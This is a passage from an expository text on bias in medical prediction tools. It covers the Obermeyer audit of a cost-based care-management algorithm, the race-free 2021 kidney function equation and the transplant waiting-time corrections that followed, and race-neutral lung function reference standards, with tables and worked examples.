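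The third comparison showed how both results could be true. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 a year less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. Simple averages don't show this shortfall because Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 a year, compared with $7,540). The kinds of care also differed, with Black patients having more emergency visits and dialysis, and less surgery and specialist care.

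An invented example shows how the three comparisons are related. In it, a year of care costs $10,000 per illness for white patients and $8,000 per illness for Black patients.

| Chronic illnesses | Cost for a white patient | Cost for a Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $30,000 | $24,000 |
| 4 | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| 5 | $50,000 | $40,000 |

A model that predicted cost perfectly would give a score of $40,000 to white patients with four illnesses and Black patients with five. The score would be calibrated for cost, because everyone who received it would cost exactly $40,000. But if the hospital enrolled everyone who scored at least $40,000, a white patient would need four illnesses to qualify and a Black patient would need five. Better cost predictions could not remove this difference, because it would exist even when the predictions had no errors.

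The model can do this without using a patient's race, because it uses what the patient's care cost last year. If a Black patient with five illnesses cost $40,000 last year, the model predicts a similar cost for next year. Adding race to the real algorithm would have changed little. Black patients cost 3% to 4% more than white patients with the same score, so including race would probably have raised their scores slightly and left most of the gap in illness.

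Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lower spending. Poverty keeps even insured people from care because they lack transport, cannot leave work or have no one to look after their children. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination or mistrust. In a trial in Oakland, California, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. The audit cannot separate these causes, but cost understates need under either one.

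### Three labels compared

Cost was a convenient label and the industry's standard. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Ziad Obermeyer, the study's lead author, said that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

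The researchers trained three models of their own on the hospital's data to find out how much the label mattered. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. All three used the same method and excluded race. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest in data set aside for testing.

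| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but none was bad at predicting the others. The racial make-up of the patients they selected varied much more. Training on chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, while the selected patients' share of all spending fell from 16.5% to 12.1%.

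Avoidable cost was a less biased label than total cost, although both are measured in dollars. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9) but almost twice as many emergency visits (0.35 compared with 0.19). Avoidable cost counts only emergency and hospital care, so it leaves out outpatient care, where spending on Black patients is furthest below spending on white patients.

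The chronic-conditions label is imperfect too, because it includes only diagnosed illnesses. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, even the model that selected the most Black patients underestimated their needs.

### What doctors did with the scores

Doctors could in principle have corrected the algorithm, since they knew their patients and made many of the enrolment decisions. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this share with what it would have been if the same number of places had been filled in other ways.

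| How the places are filled | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even this may overstate the correction, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% was not statistically significant. The patients doctors enrolled were also no sicker than patients picked at random from those with similar scores would have been. Doctors did not fully control who was enrolled, because patients had to meet administrative conditions, such as having continuous insurance and not living in a nursing home. Doctors may also have favoured patients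 they thought would benefit most, even if others were sicker. But the figures provide little evidence that a doctor's review is enough to make a biased score safe.

### The trial correction

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. This is strong evidence that the bias was not limited to one hospital.

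The two sides then tried a correction together. They kept the predictors and training process, still without race, but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

The trial showed that a developer could remove most of the measured bias without redesigning the algorithm or adding race to it. However, the new label presumably included chronic conditions, which the company also used to test it, so a large improvement on that measure was unsurprising. Comparing blood pressure and blood sugar across races at equal scores would have been a more independent test. The 84% figure also measures bias in the scores, not in who went on to get help.

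### Need and benefit

Even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the right patients, because the patients at greatest risk are not always the ones a programme would help most, as in the suicide prevention example. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems avoid the difficult task of estimating each patient's benefit by assuming that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

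Suppose a man has six illnesses, including advanced cancer, and already sees specialists every week. A woman has three illnesses, including uncontrolled diabetes, and has not seen a doctor for a year. A care manager might prevent one hospital stay for every ten patients like him and five for every ten like her. The man would still probably rank first under both the cost label and the chronic-conditions label.

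Avoidable cost may match the benefit of care management more closely than total cost does. According to the researchers, care management works mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. But a record of an emergency stay does not show whether a nurse could have prevented it.

It is unclear how ranking patients by benefit would affect the racial disparity. Black patients had worse blood pressure and blood sugar than White patients with the same scores, and doctors can often improve both with treatment, so Black patients may have had more to gain. But extra appointments will do little for a patient who cannot get time off work for the ones already available. A hospital could test this by offering places at random to patients with a wide range of scores, then comparing how many of those who were and were not offered a place later needed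 emergency care.

### A check against cost in another model

*Using massive health insurance claims data to predict very high-cost claimants* (Maisog, Li and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the limits of testing predictions against cost. Researchers at the data company Blue Health Intelligence used claims from 48 million people to predict who would cost more than $250,000 in the following year. People above that threshold made up 0.16% of the insured population but accounted for 9% of spending. The final model had 255 predictors, 39 of which described social conditions where the patient lived, including poverty, housing and the minority share of the population.

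The model separated high-cost people from others well, with an AUC of 0.91. The researchers found no evidence that it predicted too few high-cost people in areas with large minority populations. Average scores were higher in ZIP codes with a larger share of minority residents, and that share explained 47% of the variation in scores. Average spending was slightly lower in those ZIP codes, by $1.60 for each additional percentage point of minority residents, or $160 between an area with no minority residents and one with only minority residents.

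A check like this can reveal that a model's scores for minority areas are too low relative to the cost of their residents' care. The check is indirect, because it compares scores with average spending rather than with the number of people whose costs passed $250,000. It also cannot show how the model ranks Black and white people within the same ZIP code.

Above all, the check cannot distinguish areas where people spend less because they are healthy from areas where people spend less because they cannot get care. The perfect cost model in the invented example would pass any test against cost. To detect the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found, an analyst would have to test whether people in areas with larger minority populations had more illnesses than people elsewhere with the same score. Insurance claims contain the diagnoses needed for a rough version of that test.

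Maisog and colleagues acknowledge that cost differs from need and that groups with poor access to care spend less. They recommend using the model either for purely financial purposes or as one input to a decision by a health professional who knows more about the patient. Label bias is not a problem for the financial use. Insurers buy reinsurance to cover very large claims, and many policies start to pay at $250,000. To decide how much to buy, an insurer needs to know what its members will cost, whatever the reason. The second use relies on the professional's judgment as a safeguard, but this safeguard made little difference at the hospital in the Obermeyer study.

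They illustrate the model's value with a care management programme for 500 people at $10,000 each. They calculate that 199 of the 500 would be true high-cost cases, with an average cost of about $414,000, and that the programme would reduce this by 15%, for a net saving of $7.3 million. They assume the 15% reduction and apply it equally to every high-cost case. Their calculation therefore assumes that the programme can do most for the most expensive patients.

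### What has changed since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include better labels in a future version of the product, and hoped other manufacturers would do the same. The rest of the industry said little at first. Eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment to Scientific American. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to the heads of major insurers about the findings.

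Little public evidence shows what vendors then changed. Obermeyer (2024) told a Senate committee in his testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that he believed the senators' letters had had a great impact. But he also said that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", and that developers still sold many cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs". He did not identify the products.

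Obermeyer proposed that public programmes such as Medicare refuse to pay for an algorithm unless its developer states exactly what it predicts. Someone else would then test those predictions on independent data, both overall and within protected groups. The tester would need only the algorithm's output, so the developer could keep its design secret. (He disclosed that he had co-founded a company, Dandelion Health, that offers such tests free of charge.)

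Accurate labelling would solve only part of the problem. Maisog and colleagues state clearly that their model predicts cost, so it would meet the first requirement. If it predicted cost equally well for every group, it would also meet the second. A hospital could still use it to choose patients for extra help. To check whether the scores reflected need, the hospital would have to compare them with a separate measure of health, as the 2019 audit did.

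Calls for such audits have continued. In a blueprint published in January 2026, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, asked for equity audits, public descriptions of how models work and veto power for communities (DHInsights, *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI*, 2026). Runquist argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems* (2026) that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building ways to detect inequity. He provides a checklist for auditing a product before buying it and sample contract clauses for obtaining information from vendors. These proposals suggest that the checks Obermeyer asked for in 2019 are still not routine.

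Runquist notes that most of the evidence concerns bias against Black patients. The same mechanism should affect any group that gets less care than it needs, and Obermeyer mentions poor, rural and less-educated patients. A hospital could repeat the audit by insurance type, comparing the health of Medicaid and privately insured patients with the same score. The audit could not include people who were uninsured the previous year, because an algorithm that relies on insurance claims has no data to score them with.

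## Removing the race multiplier from kidney function estimates

Unlike the care-management algorithm, which disadvantaged Black patients without using race, the standard formulas for kidney function used race explicitly. For about two decades, US laboratories multiplied the estimate for Black patients by a fixed number greater than one, which made their kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result. Kidney specialists replaced these formulas in 2021 with one that omits race, and transplant hospitals have since given back waiting time to more than 21,000 Black patients. The new formula is less accurate for some people, and there is little sign so far that it has changed routine kidney care.

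### Why doctors need a formula

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of blood plasma that the kidneys filter each minute, in millilitres, adjusted for body size. A value below 60 usually means chronic kidney disease, and a value below 15 means kidney failure. Clinicians measure GFR directly by putting a marker substance into the patient's blood and timing how fast the kidneys clear it, which is slow, expensive and invasive (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, 2023).

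Doctors measure creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less. But creatinine also depends on a person's muscle mass, diet and medications. A formula converts the creatinine level into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), using age and sex to adjust roughly for these differences.

### Where the multiplier came from

The first widely used formula with a race term dates from 1999. Its developers had direct GFR measurements for 1,628 kidney patients in a trial of diet and blood pressure control. Black patients had higher creatinine than white patients of the same age, sex and measured GFR. The simplified version of the formula that laboratories adopted multiplied Black patients' results by 1.21.

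The developers explained the difference by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues object that the studies the developers cited relied on convenience samples and unvalidated muscle assessments. Staff in the trial had also assigned race by looking at skin colour, and the analysis counted Hispanic and Asian patients as white.

A research group called CKD-EPI published a more accurate formula in 2009, based on 8,254 people in ten studies. Measured GFR was 15.9% higher on average in Black participants than in others with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the new multiplier was 1.159. The US kidney research institute still lists that figure in NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is:

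eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

The difference in creatinine was real in these studies, but it was not necessarily a fixed trait of Black people. Many of the Black participants came from a single study of people with high blood pressure. That study excluded people with diabetes, and nearly half of its participants had incomes below $15,000. The multiplier made estimates worse in several African countries and among people of African descent in Europe.

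A 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.69 has an eGFR of 18.0 without the multiplier and 20.9 with it. In the United States, a patient can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once eGFR is 20 or below, or once dialysis begins. A white man with this blood test could therefore start at once, but a Black man would not qualify by eGFR until his estimate without the multiplier fell to 17.3, because 17.3 × 1.159 is 20. If that estimate fell by 1.5 points a year from 20, the multiplier would delay his start by about 1.8 years.

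### The 2021 equation

In July 2020 two kidney organisations formed a task force to reconsider the use of race. By then some hospitals had dropped the multiplier, so Black patients' estimates were calculated in the same way as everyone else's. CKD-EPI researchers tested this option against refitting the whole equation without a race term. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared both sets of estimates with direct measurements in 4,050 people who had not been in the original data. The table shows the median error in GFR points.

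| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted again without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Without a race term, the regression fits a single curve to both groups, and the curve lies closer to the larger group's data. About a third of the people in the original data were Black. Compared with the 2009 equation, estimates fell by 7.3 points for Black participants and rose by 3.4 for other participants, so the smaller group's estimates changed about twice as much.

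The 2021 equation spreads the error between Black patients and everyone else without reducing the gap between them. That gap is 7.6 points for both race-free versions, compared with 3.2 for the 2009 equation with its multiplier. Inker and colleagues found that changing the share of Black people in the original data changed which group had the larger error but not the size of the gap. The new equation fails sufficiency because, going by the median errors, an eGFR of 60 corresponds to a true value of about 64 for a Black patient and 56 for anyone else.

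Errors for individuals are often larger than this. With all three equations, 85% to 90% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value. For someone with a true GFR of 20, that range is 14 to 26.

The task force recommended that all US laboratories adopt the 2021 equation immediately, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists. The federation of European laboratory experts still supports the 2009 equation without the Black multiplier, partly because fewer Black people live in Europe, according to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes. That choice avoids the error that the 2021 equation introduces for non-Black patients.

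A second blood test, for cystatin C, could avoid much of this trade-off. Levels of this protein depend less on muscle and diet than creatinine levels do. When Inker and colleagues combined cystatin C with creatinine in a race-free equation, more than 90% of estimates were within 30% of the measured value in both groups, and the gap between groups shrank. Hsu and colleagues found that removing race made creatinine equations less accurate, even after allowing for other influences on creatinine, but that race did not affect the accuracy of cystatin C equations. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, compares the two studies. Both studies suggest that the racial difference lies in creatinine rather than in how the kidneys work. But few laboratories routinely ran the cystatin C test in 2021.

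### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which manages the US transplant waiting list, banned race-based estimates from 27 July 2022. The ban did not correct the records of Black patients whose waiting time had already started too late. In December 2022 the network's board voted unanimously to require hospitals to correct these patients' start dates, according to *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, a page from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network. The requirement took effect on 5 January 2023, and hospitals had a year to review their lists.

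To get a correction, a hospital must document that a patient's eGFR was above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or below without it. The network then backdates the patient's waiting time to the date of that test, according to a presentation by SRTR, the national transplant registry. One patient told Good Morning America that her start date had moved from April 2019 to 2015. The average wait for her blood type was four to five years, so she could already have received a kidney.

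Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results up to June 2025. By then, hospitals had corrected the waiting times of 21,119 patients, who gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time and 51,061 years in total, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the order took effect, then declined slowly, as it did for everyone else. By the end of the study, 7,484 of the patients with corrected waiting times had received a kidney, though some would have received one anyway.

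Moving some people up a waiting list moves others down, but in a commentary quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), Boulware wrote that the findings suggest other patients were not harmed. The figures mostly support this. There were about 56,000 Black candidates and 125,000 others, so if every extra kidney for Black candidates had come from the other group, that group's transplant rate would have fallen by about 2.4 per 1,000. The study's confidence interval for that group runs from a fall of 1.8 to a rise of 0.7 per 1,000, which rules out a one-for-one transfer but not a smaller loss.

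Most Black candidates gained no waiting time. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that fewer than one in three gained any, while HCPLive's counts imply about 37%. One reason is missing records. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 274 Black patients at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago whom the network had identified as possible candidates for a correction. Of them, 109 gained time, but 104 had no qualifying laboratory result in the hospital's records. Others had died, left the list or already received a transplant.

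Old results may exist at another clinic or a commercial laboratory, and Obayemi and colleagues suggest hiring staff to help patients find them. But some patients learn they have kidney disease only when they need emergency dialysis, so they have no earlier test. The correction therefore helps people who were already getting regular care most.

### Whether referrals changed

The waiting-time rule has an exact cutoff, so a change of three points can decide whether a patient qualifies. Most kidney care depends less on exact cutoffs. In *Algorithmic Changes Are Not Enough*, Cusick, Chertow and colleagues (2024) examined what happened after Stanford Health Care adopted the 2021 equation in December 2021. They tracked how many patients doctors referred to kidney specialists each quarter, using data on 547,194 adults, of whom 24,373 were Black.

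As expected, Black patients' eGFR fell by 10% on average, and 18% of their results moved to a more severe stage of disease. Referrals did not rise. The researchers extended the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened under the old equation, adjusting for how busy the specialist clinics were. They estimated 34 referrals per 10,000 Black patients per quarter with the new equation and 38 without it. The corresponding figures for specialist visits were 188 and 189.

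Neither difference was statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its confidence interval for the change in referrals of Black patients runs from a 43% fall to a 23% rise.

Cusick and colleagues offer several explanations. Doctors also consider protein in the urine, diabetes and blood pressure when they decide on a referral. Among all patients whose stage changed, 58% moved between the two mildest stages, where a referral is unlikely. The clinics were also under strain, and the median time from referral to visit rose from 32 days in 2019 to 100 days in 2023. The researchers did not examine transplants or drug prescriptions, where the equation could matter more.

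Effects elsewhere may depend on whether hospitals use the new equation. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted it unevenly.

### Drug doses and other objections

Doctors give lower doses of many drugs to patients with weak kidneys, and avoid some drugs entirely. An estimate that is too low can therefore deprive a patient of an effective treatment. According to research described by Medical Xpress (2021), dropping race adjustment would raise the share of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 5.2% to 10.6% in a national survey, and from 12.4% to 21.6% among Veterans Affairs patients. The researchers warned of large changes in the use of drugs whose dose depends on kidney function.

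This is a good argument against dropping the multiplier from the old equation, but it applies less to the 2021 equation. Suppose doctors should not prescribe a certain drug below an eGFR of 30. A 50-year-old Black man with an eGFR of 33 under the 2009 equation would have 28.5 without the multiplier and would lose the drug. The 2021 equation gives him 30.1, so he could keep it. The old equation also had risks, because an estimate that is too high can lead to an overdose. Some prescribing uses neither equation. Cancer doctors still use a 1976 formula with no race term, though its developers based it on only 249 Canadian men.

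The 2021 equation also has a drawback for patients who are not Black, because it raises their estimates. At Stanford, 12% of their results moved to a milder stage. A white 50-year-old man whose old estimate was 19 now gets about 20.2, so he has to get sicker before his transplant waiting time can start. Inker and colleagues nevertheless think the new equation may be more equitable than dropping the multiplier from the old equation, because it averages the difference across everyone. Black Americans are also more than three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure, so a missed diagnosis is a greater concern for them. Whether that justifies a small delay for other patients is a question of values. Wider use of cystatin C would reduce the errors in both groups and make the choice less important.

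Many doctors and hospitals still want to keep race adjustments in medicine, according to The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025). David Jones, a Harvard historian of medicine, told The Markup that many of the adjustments began as well-intentioned attempts to serve Black patients better, but that their creators did not check carefully enough how the tools worked in practice. A growing number of medical specialties have moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

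### Using race only in training

A method first posted in December 2025 uses race during training to reduce unequal errors, but the finished model does not need a patient's race as an input. Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, applied it to 67,901 primary care patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. They used records from 2017 and 2018 to predict kidney failure in 2019, which 2,817 of the patients had. The predictors included eGFR, blood pressure, diabetes, age and sex.

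The method adds a penalty to the usual prediction error that training minimises for each of three groups (Black, Asian and non-white Hispanic patients). The penalty applies if the model gives lower risks to patients in that group who develop kidney failure than to white patients who develop it. The aim is equal sensitivity, which is half of the separation criterion. The researchers chose equal sensitivity because missing a patient who needs treatment does more harm than treating one who does not.

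In practice, the penalty changes how much each patient counts in training. A patient in a penalised group who develops kidney failure gets this weight:

weight = 1 + penalty / share of the group who develop kidney failure

About 7% of the Black patients developed kidney failure. With a penalty of 0.07, each Black patient with kidney failure would count as two patients (1 + 0.07/0.07), while each white patient with kidney failure would count as about 0.7. Everyone else would still count as one. The model would then rely more on whatever signs of kidney failure are common among Black patients, but it would still give two patients with identical records the same prediction, regardless of race.

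The table compares the ordinary model with two penalised versions. A gap is how many percentage points lower a model's sensitivity was for a group than for white patients.

| Model | Overall sensitivity | Black gap | Hispanic gap | Asian gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38% | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| Penalised, best overall | 39% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Penalised, Asian gap nearly closed | 27% | 4 | 1 | 2 |

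The best version closed two of the gaps without lowering overall sensitivity. Its accuracy also stayed at 95%, but accuracy is a weak test here because a model that flagged nobody would be right for 96% of patients. Closing most of the gap for Asian patients meant missing many more cases overall. Only about 100 of the 1,434 Asian patients developed kidney failure, so the model had few cases in this group to learn from. The researchers left out American Indian and Pacific Islander patients because there were even fewer of them.

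The size of the original gaps is somewhat uncertain. In a separate breakdown of the ordinary model, Nakamoto and colleagues give a sensitivity of 38% for both Black and white patients and 40% for Hispanic patients, which would leave only the Asian gap to close. They do not explain why the two sets of figures differ. The label may also be slightly biased, because it counts anyone with an eGFR below 15 on the 2021 equation as having kidney failure, and that equation tends to underestimate Black patients' kidney function.

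It is also unclear whether the improvement would carry over to other clinics. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (Kumar and Rose, 2026) tested a related approach, which gives small racial groups more weight when training a model to predict in-hospital deaths from heart failure. Its effect on fairness depended on the type of model and on how closely the hospital's patients resembled those in the training data. A hospital adopting such a model would have to check the model's sensitivity in each racial group among its own patients.

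## Averaging racial groups in lung function standards

In lung tests, doctors compare the volume of air a patient breathes out with the volume expected of a healthy person, which they used to adjust for race. The adjustment lowered the expected volume for Black patients, so their lungs looked healthier than those of white patients with the same result. Race adjustment had the same effect in kidney tests. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single standard for all patients that averages four racial groups, and its European counterpart endorsed the change. The new standard finds more lung disease in Black patients, which could entitle more of them to disability pay but also bar more of them from jobs such as firefighting.

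### From a breath to a score

In spirometry, a patient breathes in fully and then blows into a tube as hard as possible. The machine records the volume blown out in the first second (FEV1) and the total volume (FVC). Taller people have bigger lungs, and adults lose lung volume as they age, so clinicians compare both figures with those a reference equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height, and in some versions the same race.

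Doctors then calculate a score:

percent of predicted = measured volume / predicted volume × 100

A score between 80% and 120% usually counts as normal. Many laboratories prefer a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the measured and predicted volumes. A z-score below about −1.64 counts as abnormal, although 5% of the healthy reference group falls below that cutoff by definition. The ratio of FEV1 to FVC, which doctors use to detect blocked airways, differs little by race.

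### How one standard replaced four

Before the American Civil War, Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor who defended slavery, claimed that Black people's lungs had a "deficiency" of 20%. In 1974 Rossiter and Weill proposed a correction of 13.2% after measuring asbestos workers, and attributed the difference mainly to body build. In 1978 a federal rule on cotton dust adopted a race adjustment to protect Black workers, who would otherwise have failed employers' lung tests more often. Hospitals were slower to adjust for race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi recount that 53% of the 181 North American laboratories in a 1990 survey made no correction. The American and European societies did not recommend race-specific equations until 2005.

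The Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research network, based its race-specific standard, GLI-2012, on tests of 74,187 people who did not smoke and reported no lung symptoms. About 77% were white, 5% African American, 7% Northeast Asian and 11% Southeast Asian. The standard had separate predictions for each group, and averaged the four sets of predictions for everyone else, in a category called "Other".

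In 2022 the network used the same data to produce GLI-Global, which predicts volume from age, sex and height alone. The network gave more weight to people from the smaller groups so that all four groups would count equally, and as a result each African American participant counts roughly 16 times as much as each white participant.

The American Thoracic Society explained its recommendation in a statement by Bhakta, Bime and colleagues (2023), *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*. They object that a race-specific standard can make damage look normal. If polluted air has reduced lung volumes throughout a group, a standard based on that group counts the reduced volumes as normal. Thirty of the 33 participants in the society's workshop supported the change. Bhakta and colleagues acknowledge that GLI-Global is a composite of racial groups and its healthy volunteers had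 also been exposed to things that harm the lungs.

The averaging also has a technical flaw. The weights do not depend on age, so the four groups count equally only across the whole age range, and white participants have more influence among the oldest adults. Graham, Marcoux and colleagues (2025) found in *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry* that, for women over 78 and men over 91 of average height, GLI-Global predicts a larger FVC than GLI-2012 did for any of the four groups. They recommend using the old "Other" category for everyone, because it averages the four predictions separately at each age.

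The flaw distorts results at other ages too. Graham and colleagues found that between ages 65 and 95, the yearly percentage loss of FVC predicted by GLI-Global is 35% smaller for women and 26% smaller for men than that predicted by GLI-2012. Older patients' scores can therefore fall through normal ageing alone. GLI-Global also predicts too little growth in children and adolescents. However, the new standard rarely turns a white adult's normal result into an abnormal one. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two standards at Massachusetts General Hospital. Only 22 of 22,297 white patients, with an average age of 88 among the 22, moved from normal to abnormal, the opposite of the usual direction for white patients.

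### What the average assumes about harmful exposures

Black Americans' lung volumes are on average 12% to 15% lower than those of white Americans of the same age, sex and height, according to *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*. Some of this gap may come from pollution, premature birth, childhood infections and dangerous work. One would need to know how much of the gap comes from these causes to decide what lung volume is healthy for a Black patient.

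GLI-Global's developers made no estimate of this, but Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that their standard implies one. They treat a person's lung function as an ideal volume minus a loss from harmful exposures. They then calculate the share of a group's gap that the new standard treats as the result of worse exposures:

share = (GLI-Global prediction − group's own prediction) / (white prediction − group's own prediction)

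The group's own prediction and the white prediction both come from GLI-2012. A share of 0% means that the whole gap counts as healthy under the new standard, and 100% means that the group's predicted volumes are the same as those for white people.

Suppose GLI-2012 predicts an FEV1 of 3.0 litres for a Black woman and 3.5 litres for a white woman of the same age and height. Using national survey data, Adibi and Sadatsafavi found that the new standard, which averages racial groups, raises predictions for Black adults by 62% of the gap between the Black and white values. The new prediction for the Black woman is therefore 3.0 + 0.62 × 0.5, or 3.31 litres. If she blows 2.7 litres, her score falls from 90% of predicted (2.7/3.0) to 82% (2.7/3.31).

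Adibi and colleagues had earlier estimated from the same national survey that social conditions explained 26% of the gap in FEV1 between Black and white adults. Using that estimate would put the standard at 3.13 litres and the woman's score at 86%. For Asian adults, the new standard implies that social conditions explain 39% of the gap, while Adibi and colleagues estimated 7%.

The 26% is uncertain and may be too low. Bhakta and colleagues cite a systematic review in which social and economic factors explained from 2% to 43% of the FEV1 gap. Such studies usually measure income and education, which miss much of what happens to lungs in the womb and in childhood. In a 1996 study of South African bank workers, a broader measure of social status explained as much of the variation in lung function as race did. The rest of the gap is therefore not necessarily genetic.

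The 62% figure is no better justified, because it depends on which groups the network happened to average. Averaging only the Black and white predictions equally would have given 3.25 litres, or a share of 50%.

A single average raises the standard for Black patients from 3.0 litres to 3.31 and lowers it for white patients from 3.5 to 3.31. If harmful exposures have made Black patients' lungs smaller than they would otherwise be, that is a reason to raise the standard for Black patients but not to lower it for white patients.

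### Equal averages or equal meaning

Removing race from the standard makes the average score differ by race. The table continues the example.

| | Score under GLI-2012 | Score under GLI-Global |
|---|---|---|
| Average healthy Black woman, 3.0 litres | 100% | 91% |
| Average healthy white woman, 3.5 litres | 100% | 106% |
| Black patient, 2.7 litres | 90% | 82% |
| White patient, 2.7 litres | 77% | 82% |

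GLI-2012, which uses race, meets the independence criterion because it gives healthy people in both groups the same average score. To do this, it gives two women from different groups different scores for the same measured volume. GLI-Global, which doesn't use race, gives them the same score, so the group with smaller average volumes gets lower scores on average. Using race in the equation removes this difference between the groups because decisions depend on the measured volume divided by the prediction, not on the prediction itself.

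Adibi and Sadatsafavi argue that GLI-Global meets the sufficiency criterion, under which a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. They cite Burney and Hooper, who found in 2012 that Black and white Americans with the same FVC in litres had the same risk of death. If so, a Black patient and a white patient who both score 90% under GLI-2012 face different risks, because the Black patient breathes out less air.

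This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Bhakta and colleagues point out, lung disease causes little of the difference in death rates between Black and white Americans. Any change that lowers Black people's scores relative to white people's will make the scores match death rates more closely, even if the change doesn't reflect the health of their lungs. The society therefore accepts in its own statement that the better match may be a coincidence.

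Sufficiency also doesn't determine where the standard should be set. A standard based on white people alone would give everyone the same score for the same breath, and Adibi and Sadatsafavi count it as meeting the criterion. But it could label almost 40% of African American adults as having reduced lung function, according to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*. Choosing among single standards largely means deciding how low a volume must be before doctors call it abnormal.

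The societies could have learned from the impossibility theorem that no standard would satisfy every fairness criterion. Adibi and Sadatsafavi checked seven documents in which medical societies reconsidered race in clinical tools, including the lung statement. None cited the theorem or used the terms of fairness research.

### A flawed standard that predicted death best

A reference equation predicts how much air a patient would blow out if healthy. Nobody can measure that volume in a patient who is ill, so researchers can't check the prediction directly. They could test the equation on healthy volunteers, but GLI-Global would fail because, by design, it predicts too much for healthy Black people and too little for healthy white people. Many studies have therefore compared how well each standard's scores predict symptoms, hospital stays or death.

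Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested this approach with a plainly wrong standard that predicted the same FEV1 for everyone, whether a small woman of 85 or a tall man of 25. Their data came from survey participants who had smoked or had a lung condition or symptoms. The table shows the AUC for each standard.

| Outcome | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Same prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
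| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Hospital stay in the past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Wheezing in the past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

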